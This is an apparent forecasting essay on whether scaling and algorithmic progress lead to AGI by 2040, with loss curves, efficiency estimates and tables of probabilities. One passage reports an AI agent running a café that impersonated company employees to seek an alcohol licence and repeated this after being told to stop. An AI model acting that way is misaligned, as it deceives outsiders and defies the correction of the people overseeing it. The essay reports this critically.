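The most direct evidence on whether pre-training still works came in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's pre-trained models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the loss itself, and perplexity expresses it as a number of equally likely choices. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, so its average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

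*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (lower is better) and that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, differed little from it. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, fell a long way by GPT-6.2, and dropped further with the next internal model. OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8, and one with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics.

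Taken at face value, the series shows that pre-training had stalled at OpenAI, as the pessimists of 2025 said, but that they were wrong to think it was finished. It also helps explain why AI kept improving during the stall. Long reasoning doesn't lower the loss of the pre-trained model, so most of the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 don't appear in the series. Epoch AI summarized Ord's view as being that inference was the only kind of scaling left. The drop in the series in 2026 suggests that this was premature.

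The shape of the curve may be misleading, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the plot corrects for this. If the new method used 10% fewer tokens for the same text, a model that predicted the text equally well would score about 1.01 instead of 0.91, because each token would carry more information. The models may therefore have improved more during the apparent stall than the plot shows. The sharp fall in 2026 is harder to explain this way, because it came long after the switch.

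thezvi also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and notes that OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of text. That text is OpenAI's internal codebase, so a company that trained on more code could lower its score without getting much better at predicting anything else. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokens and reported 0.819, close to the model underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes an error specific to OpenAI's models less likely, but it doesn't check the scores of the older ones. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

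The series can't show how much of the gain came from compute alone. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI helping with the work. Better algorithms also lower the loss, so only the increase in effective compute can be estimated. That estimate depends on the lowest loss possible on this data, which OpenAI says it doesn't know.

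The table shows how much the assumed error floor changes the answer if reducible error shrinks with effective compute at the rate Hoffmann and colleagues found. The last column covers a further fall to 0.69, in the range where OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities".

| Assumed floor | Reducible error left after the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 | Growth in effective compute needed for that fall | Further growth needed to reach 0.69 |
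|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 3 times | 2 times |
| 0.4 | 71% | 10 times | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 52% | 74 times | 42 times |

A floor of zero would mean that a model could predict the code perfectly, which OpenAI doesn't expect, so the first row is only a lower bound. If the floor is 0.6, the next improvement would take about 20 times as much compute as it would with a floor of zero. But OpenAI expects small reductions in loss to correspond to larger gains in ability near the floor. If so, a flattening loss curve would be poor evidence that models had stopped getting more capable.

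### When each gain costs more

Returns to pre-training have always diminished. In the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible error, so every step takes ten times as much compute as the last and removes less error. Progress looked steady because developers kept multiplying their spending. Scaling has worked this way since 2020, so diminishing returns don't imply that the gains are about to stop.

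The gains from more compute could still stop in several ways. The loss could get close to its floor, reinforcement learning could reach a ceiling that no better model or method raises, or some tasks could remain impossible however long a model works on them. Researchers have seen the last two kinds of limit in particular models, but later models have so far gone past many of them.

Compute will probably grow more slowly after 2030, which would slow the gains from pre-training. If all of the compute goes into well-balanced pre-training, reducible error falls by about 19% a year when compute grows fourfold annually, 10% when it doubles, and 6% when it grows 1.5 times. With fourfold growth until 2030, the reducible error that year would be about 35% of that of a model trained on Grok 4's compute in 2025. By 2040 it would be about 12% if compute doubled each year after 2030, or 19% if it grew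 1.5 times a year. These figures leave out better algorithms, which would lower the error further, and assume that developers don't run short of data.

Nobody knows how low the error has to be for AGI, and small changes in that requirement shift the date a lot. If the reducible error had to fall to a quarter of the 2025 model's, that would take about 8,000 times the compute, which would be available between 2033 and 2035 on the same projection. If it had to fall to an eighth, that would take nearly 800,000 times the compute. That much would be available around the end of 2039 if compute doubles every year after 2030, but not until about 2046 if it grows 1.5 times a year.

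## Measuring gains from better algorithms

Better algorithms would bring those dates forward, possibly by a lot. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, they would supply the factor of 800,000 in a little over 12 years, even if nobody trained a model with more compute than in 2025. If they cut it to a sixth each year, that would take less than eight years. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from less than 2 times to about 20 times, partly because they measure different things.

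### Comparing models across years

When researchers compare how much compute two training methods need for the same performance, they also credit the newer method with the gains from every other improvement, including better training data. For that reason, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress".

The earliest measurements covered image classification. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet and found the 44-fold gain over seven years that Davidson used in his prior. That is about 1.7 times a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later estimated that the compute needed for image classification halves every nine months, an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year. Both rates are below the threefold figure that Genewein and colleagues give for AlexNet.

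*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate for language models. It fits a scaling formula to hundreds of models released since 2012, with each parameter and each token counting for more every year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. A recalculation with newer data gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for that yearly factor.

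The fit assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time, which they don't. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, researchers using the formula can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with the capability score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

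capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta used the same recipe with different amounts of compute, so b stays fixed. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the best models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was

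e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates differ widely across the three generations. Llama 2 had a k of 0.20, which implies a 4× gain per year, while Llama 3.1 had a k of 0.12, which implies about 20×. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so algorithms must have contributed more of the observed progress. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50× per year. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which later experiments call into question.

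Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated a 3.5-fold annual gain from better algorithms, measuring performance by METR's time horizon. Their interval is wide, from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Matching last year's best model with less compute is easier than using the same compute to surpass it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured how quickly compute requirements fall for a level of capability that models have already reached. According to Epoch AI, his median estimate was that they fall by a factor of 16 a year. His overall guess was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

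This method often relies on only a few models at each level of performance, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes catching up seem to take less compute than it does. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute. But researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their data because this extra compute could distort the link between a model's capability and the compute in its final training run. Distillation also doesn't help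 much in going beyond the larger model.

The rate at the frontier is the relevant one for forecasting when AGI will first exist, and the main estimates of it are a factor of 3 to 6 a year. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon other developers could build a similar system, or how soon an expensive one would fall within the cost limit.

The frontier rate could be higher than 6 times a year, because most estimates miss much of the progress in reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for this training. On some science and maths benchmarks, early reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with roughly ten times as much compute, though they also used more compute at inference. Epoch AI guesses that the total gain is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but describes the evidence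 as "pretty shoddy".

### Separating efficiency from lower prices

Prices are another measure of efficiency, but they also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled a large dataset of the cost of running models on benchmarks and found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which any company can host. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. For example, if the price of achieving a given score with open models falls by a factor of 4 in a year and hardware prices fall by a factor of 1.3, algorithms account for a factor of 4 / 1.3, or about 3. Their actual estimate is also about 3 times a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rose 3 to 18 times a year, because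 the models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this result alongside the 2024 language-model estimate and an informal guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three numbers are close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because one is about training a model, one is about running it, and one is a guess. A developer can make a model much cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

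*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates of the gains from better algorithms, one for running models and three for training them. The result was about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

### How much comes from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers have gained more from improving their data than from redesigning their networks. They used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the pages heavily and add text written by other models.

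Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each stage between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data raised efficiency 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one raised it only 3.7-fold. Changing both together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold gain obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

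These results may not carry over to the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so they depend more on high-quality training text than large models do. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements in network design are valuable mainly because they stop very large training runs from failing, and an experiment on small models doesn't measure that benefit.

If much of the past gain did come from data, it may be hard to repeat. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed collection. Text generated by AI might extend the gains, but Patel and Han didn't test it.

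Data can also make progress look faster than it is. When developers choose training data that resembles the benchmarks, a model's scores rise more than its ability to do other work. Epoch AI adjusts for this only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to new tasks.

### A few changes that matter most at scale

Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains mostly to many small improvements, but the best experimental evidence for language models suggests otherwise. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular improvements (a method called ablation). Most of the changes increased efficiency by less than a factor of two.

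They also compared a modern network with an LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017. At the smallest scale, all the changes they tested together made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so here too the improvements overlapped. Even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, the total came to less than 100 times, while the 2024 estimate implies about 22,000 times over roughly a decade.

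Most of this difference could come from improvements that help more as compute grows. The largest was the transformer, the 2017 network design that most current language models use. In the experiments, reducible error was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.093 for a modern transformer and −0.067 for an LSTM. With those exponents, the transformer's advantage in compute efficiency roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold.

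Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP. At that scale, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer increases efficiency by a factor of 352. Balancing model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted adds a factor of 2.6. The total gain is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain.

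This is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves have to hold for another five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Published or implied range |
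|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7 times | None |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute to reach a given prediction error | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a given capability score | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute to reach a given time horizon | 3.5 times | 1.9–37 |
| Scher | Compute to catch up with an existing model | 16 times | 2–200, around a guess of 20 |
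| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model, without hardware gains | 3 times | None |
| Patel and Han | Small models with 2019 and 2025 methods | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | LSTMs and modern transformers, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 1.8–2.6 |

The narrow ranges for the two sets of experiments reflect only measurement error or one changed assumption. They leave out the greater uncertainty about whether small models are a good guide to large ones, so the estimates with the narrowest ranges are not necessarily the most reliable.

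When gains depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers discover nothing new and train the same kind of transformer with more compute every year. Its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because its advantage widens with scale, but would not grow at all relative to a plain transformer. A forecaster who applies a historical rate measured against LSTMs to today's models may be projecting gains that developers have already used up.

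Scale can't explain all of the gains, though. Epoch AI observes that capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers could also discover another design with a steeper scaling curve than the transformer's, but we can't predict when from the past rate of progress.

### What happens when compute slows

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If compute growth later slows to 1.5-fold a year and efficiency still grows threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

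But efficiency probably wouldn't keep growing threefold. Some of its past growth came from using the transformer at larger scales, and researchers need compute to find new improvements. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer has to pay for big experiments to find out which ones still work at that scale.

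Whitfill and colleagues built a model of this second kind of dependence. They assume that algorithms improve through experiments, that experiments need compute, and that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a while, efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute:

ln(yearly growth in efficiency) = r × ln(yearly growth in experimental compute)

In the example above, if experimental and training compute grow together, r is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. When compute growth slows to a factor of 1.5 a year, efficiency growth slows to a factor of 1.5^0.79, or about 1.4, and effective compute grows by a factor of only 2.1 a year. The middle column below shows an intermediate case, in which half of the growth in efficiency (on a logarithmic scale) depends on compute.

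| Yearly growth in compute | Effective compute if efficiency doesn't depend on compute | If half of its growth does | If all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 times | 12 times | 12 times |
| 2 times | 6 times | 4.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 1.5 times | 4.5 times | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |

Compounded over ten years, growth of 4.5 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 3.4 million, while growth of 2.1 times a year multiplies it by about 1,400. Under the Chinchilla formula, reducible error would fall by about 21% a year at the faster rate and 11% at the slower rate, compared with 6% from the growth in compute alone.

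Whitfill and colleagues used their model to calculate how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay milestones on METR's time-horizon measure. They took OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028, and held the 2029–2030 growth rate constant from then on. In their projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than it would on the simple trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

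A partial test compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, each tenfold increase in compute made the time horizon roughly 2.8 times longer, with similar slopes in both families. The gains seemed to level off slightly at the top of that range. Allowing for this increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

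Their dates are too late in at least one respect, because they start from METR's old seven-month doubling time and horizons have since grown faster. The model also leaves out the number of researchers, but adding it makes little difference. If compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. It matters more that the model leaves out AI that does the research itself, which could weaken the link between compute and new ideas.

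The 2.8-fold figure can be used to estimate how much this dependence matters for 2040. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year until the end of 2030, which implies that horizons double about every seven months, and compute growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours at 80% reliability, the software horizon reaches a working year in 2032 if efficiency keeps growing threefold a year, or in 2034 if efficiency growth slows with compute growth. In a field where horizons are a thousand times shorter, the dates are 2042 and 2055. These dates are probably too late, for the same reason as before, but the gaps between them show that the assumption matters little for software and a great deal for the fields that lag furthest behind.

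A forecaster should therefore choose a path for compute first, then estimate how fast efficiency would grow on that path. The middle column of the table is a reasonable central case. The evidence that gains depend on scale comes from small experiments, and improvements in data may need less compute than new network designs do. But treating the two growth rates as independent would make the forecast too confident, because fast progress in algorithms would make up for slow growth in compute more often in the forecast than it probably would in reality.

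## Checking what current systems still lack

All of these projections assume that more effective compute will eventually produce every ability that most cognitive work needs. But many researchers argue that the current approach lacks something scaling can't supply, so progress will level off short of AGI.

Nobody can test a claim that AI systems lack some ability until its advocate names a task. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, named one in a 2022 interview. He thought no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so a language model would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. LeCun had underestimated how much about the world is described in text, though he could still be right that text is a poor way to learn about it.

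For each ability that current systems are said to lack, a forecaster needs to ask whether most cognitive work requires it, and what result would show that the current approach can supply it.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI's main handicap is that it doesn't learn on the job. New employees are often of little use for months, then improve as they get to know the firm and correct their mistakes. A model forgets what it learned on a task unless someone saves notes or includes the lesson in the next round of training. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

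Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, similarly objects that language models learn to imitate what people say, when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a standard argument for relying on more computation, so sceptics emphasised his agreement with Gary Marcus on the limits of language models, as R&D World reports.

Patel's argument would be weaker if an AI worker were much better after two months in a job than a fresh copy with the same documents. It would also be weaker if AI did most jobs well without learning this way, and there is some evidence of that. Wiblin notes that AI agents became useful to programmers in late 2025, although he saw no progress on continual learning. A model can also read a company's files in minutes and pick up some of what a new employee takes months to learn.

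The gap hasn't closed. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after someone told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. This may be a failure of honesty more than of memory, but a human manager who responded to correction that way would lose the job.

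### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. By that standard, a model that needs trillions of words to learn to write isn't very intelligent, however well it writes. If a system mastered unfamiliar games about as quickly as people do, that would be evidence that AI can learn as efficiently as people.

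ARC-AGI-3 is close to that test, and its scores rose steeply during 2026, which is a large change for an ability that scaling supposedly couldn't provide. But developers can train models on similar games, and a puzzle is much simpler than a new job. Wiblin still lists learning from few examples among the areas where models are far weaker than people.

Inefficient learning matters less for AGI than it might seem, because a developer pays for the training data once and can then run millions of copies of the model. It is a serious obstacle only where data is scarce, as in a new area of law or a firm with unusual customers.

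### Models of the physical world

LeCun's broader argument is that children take in far more data through their eyes than models get from text. By his 2024 estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That adds up to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times the text that developers then used to train a large model. He concludes that AI needs video and similar data to learn how the world behaves.

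AGI as defined here doesn't require a robot that can clear a table, but engineers, architects and logistics planners do need physical judgement. In an October 2025 talk, Marcus gave examples of image models that drew five hands when he wanted three and produced wiring diagrams that might kill someone. The café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application.

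These are anecdotes, and Marcus's are more than a year old. A blind comparison of AI and human building plans or delivery schedules would be a better test. If AI kept failing it while improving at everything else, LeCun's case would be much stronger.

### Reliability over long work

LeCun and others have also argued that errors compound over long tasks, so a model with a 1% error rate per step would complete a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Wiblin recalls that in late 2025 many people thought AI would have to become 100 times more reliable before it could do significant jobs.

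The calculation assumes that every mistake is final. If the model notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and its chance of finishing the 500 steps rises to 61%. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning that rewards recovery both help models notice and repair mistakes.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents slop and expected that making them work would take a decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin's best explanation for the change is that more scaling and reinforcement learning made errors at each step rare enough for delegation to be worthwhile.

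So a permanent limit on reliability looks unlikely. The remaining doubt is about jobs that need 99% success or better.

### Original insight

A common objection to language models is that they only recombine what people have already written. Mathematics is a good place to test it, because a proof of a long-open problem can't have been in the training data.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had been trying to prove it. The model worked through possible approaches one by one and borrowed a technique from another branch of mathematics. Wiblin was unsure how to interpret the result, and said in July that he would be more impressed if a model suddenly reconceived a problem.

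Much more followed by the end of November.

| Date in 2026 | Result | State of verification |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI: the Erdős unit distance conjecture is false | Mathematicians have studied the argument |
| 1 August | OpenAI: ten problems on which progress had stalled for at least a decade | Computer-checkable proofs of all ten |
| August | Anthropic: at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros obey the Riemann Hypothesis, up from 41.6% | Two Anthropic mathematicians validated it; also a formal proof |
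| September | OpenAI: a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics | Full validation could take years |
| October | OpenAI: hundreds of results, including the Unique Games Conjecture | Computer-checkable proofs of some |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude: the Riemann Hypothesis | Independent groups certified the statement and proof |
| 23 November | Anthropic, then OpenAI: VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem | Computer-checked, but no human had checked Anthropic's proof |
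| 23 November | Three computer scientists, with GPT-6.2 Astra: a faster way to find the cheapest network linking a set of points | The three checked it themselves |

Most of the computer checks use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the ones before, and people have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. People still have to check that the statement being proved is really the famous problem, because Lean can't.

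The Riemann Hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities ran Alpöge's 17 million lines of code through several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof within a day. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis, but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims. The Navier–Stokes result is less settled, and Todd wrote in October that formally validating it could take several years.

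Far more AI proofs have been verified than understood. The day after OpenAI's October release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. He counts 372 results, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706. The mathematician James Maynard said much the same about the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

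AI supplied more of the insight for some results than for others. Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied crucial later steps, some of them in areas where Alpöge says he isn't yet an expert. The researchers behind the network result gave AI more of the credit. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes them as saying that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code".

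Any definition of recombination that covers all this would probably also cover most human mathematics. Spending huge sums on search doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation either. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the computing cost of its ten August results at about $2,000, though that may leave out failed attempts.

Hardly anyone expected AI to solve a major open problem so soon. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050.

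However, people chose all the famous problems, and a proof is either right or wrong. The results are strong evidence that AI can have original ideas when it can check them. They are weaker evidence that it can decide which questions are worth asking, or have good ideas in fields where nobody can check the answer.

### Judgement in messy work

Most professionals have to decide what to pay attention to, satisfy people who want different things, and make choices whose effects take months to appear, though they never need an idea on the scale of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The strongest remaining argument against the current approach is that reinforcement learning can't teach these skills well, because nobody can score them quickly and accurately.

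Wiblin collected results from several tests of such work in July 2026.

| Test | What AI has to do | Earlier result | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Best models beat professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025 | Graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 | About $1,000 a year earlier | About $10,000; a good human might make over $60,000 |
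| Andon Labs' café, Stockholm | Manage two baristas, supplies and permits | $18,000 in the bank at the start | $2,000 after two months |
| Andon Labs' shop, San Francisco | Run a real shop | $94,000 at opening | $64,000 after about three months |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in areas such as product management | None | The best model got everything right in about 3% of tasks |

OpenAI built GDPval from tasks written by experienced professionals. Scores have improved impressively, but AI graders produced the later scores, and human graders might have given lower ones. The tasks also come with clear instructions, which removes much of what makes a job messy.

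The real businesses are better tests of judgement. The café opened, found suppliers and sold over $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries, but its agent sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. The shop's agent handled most daily operations but did almost no long-term planning. Both businesses lost money, as many new businesses do under human managers. Two businesses are too few to compare AI managers with typical human ones.

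Strict scoring helps explain the 3% score on AA-Briefcase, because a model must meet every requirement of a task to pass it. If a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. At 95% per requirement, the score would be about 36%. A low score on a test like this can therefore rise quickly, as FrontierMath scores did.

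The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers were paid to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and video production. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. At the index's release in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That score predates the agents that changed Karpathy's mind, so it is weak evidence about late 2026.

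Wiblin describes progress on messy work as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He considers this continued failure his only major reason in 2026 to expect AGI later. The tests of messy work have too little in common with coding benchmarks to tell whether the gap between clean and messy work is shrinking.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks spreads

The forecast depends heavily on whether reinforcement learning on maths and code also makes AI better at work that can't be checked automatically. If it does, developers can keep scaling what already works. Otherwise, AI could become superhuman at writing proofs and programs but remain mediocre at management.

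Some transfer is plausible, because a model that learns to plan, notice contradictions and abandon a bad approach while proving theorems can use the same habits in a market analysis. But much of a manager's skill is knowing what a good result would look like, which a maths problem specifies in advance. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That leaves open whether the skills transfer to work that is hard to test. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI might solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

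Transfer to writing looks weak. In late November 2026, after the Riemann Hypothesis had been proved, thezvi still judged AI "remarkably bad" at prose. The journalist Kelsey Piper had models continue scenes from an obscure detective novel and found that they wrote better when told to predict the next passage than when told to write it. This suggests that pre-training gives models more ability than they usually show, and that later training may even hinder it.

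GDPval scores rose sharply on reports and plans that have no single right answer, which seems to be evidence of transfer. But developers may have trained models directly on similar tasks, with other models as graders. That would be a useful way to improve the models, but the gains wouldn't come from transfer.

A developer could measure how well training on maths and code transfers to messy tasks by comparing three copies of one model. The first gets no further training, the second gets reinforcement learning on maths and code, and the third gets the same amount on messy tasks that experts have graded. People then judge all three on new messy tasks without knowing which copy is which. If the copies succeed on 20%, 26% and 32% of the tasks, training on maths and code produced half the improvement that training on messy tasks did. AI companies may have run experiments like this, but Wiblin knows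 of no published results.

Even weak transfer wouldn't rule out the current approach. Developers could still pay experts to grade more work or build better simulations of businesses. The hardest cases are decisions whose results take years to appear, because real experience provides so few examples to learn from.

### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

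This is evidence that the sceptical view was mainstream, but it deserves little weight now. The responses predate nearly all the results in this section. The wording is also ambiguous, because "scaling up" could mean only making the same models bigger, which is much narrower than the current approach as defined here. AI researchers surveyed a few months earlier had also expected a major mathematical result almost 30 years later than it came.

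### The probability that the current approach suffices

The current approach "suffices" if it would reach AGI with enough compute and ordinary improvements, without a basic change in method. It could suffice even if that much compute isn't available by 2040.

One way to estimate the chance that a gap will keep the current approach from reaching AGI is to multiply the chance that AGI requires closing the gap by the chance that the current approach can't close it. The numbers below are judgements, and readers can replace any that seem wrong.

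| Gap | AGI requires closing it | If so, the current approach can't | Chance that it blocks AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Learning from few examples | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Models of the physical world | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Reliability over long work | 90% | 8% | 7% |
| Original insight | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Judgement where success is hard to check | 80% | 25% | 20% |

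Under this definition, AGI needs little original insight because it only has to do most cognitive work as well as the median professional. It can also fail at a large minority of work, so a gap prevents AGI only if it affects many jobs.

If the gaps were independent, the chance that none of them blocks AGI would be 0.85 × 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.99 × 0.80, or 54%. They clearly aren't, because a system that learned well on the job would probably also learn from fewer examples and develop better judgement. If the other gaps blocked AGI only in cases where judgement also did, the chance would be 80%. The midpoint of these two figures is 67%, and a 5% allowance for a gap nobody has named lowers it to 64%. A reasonable estimate is therefore about 65%, though anything from 45% to 85% is defensible.

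Future tests of messy work should change this estimate considerably. Suppose someone opens fifty AI-run shops and compares them with similar shops run by humans. A forecaster might give the AI-run shops a 70% chance of matching the human-run ones by the end of 2028 if the current approach suffices, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Success would then raise the estimate from 65% to about 87%, and failure would lower it to about 41%.

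## Estimating the chance of a different route

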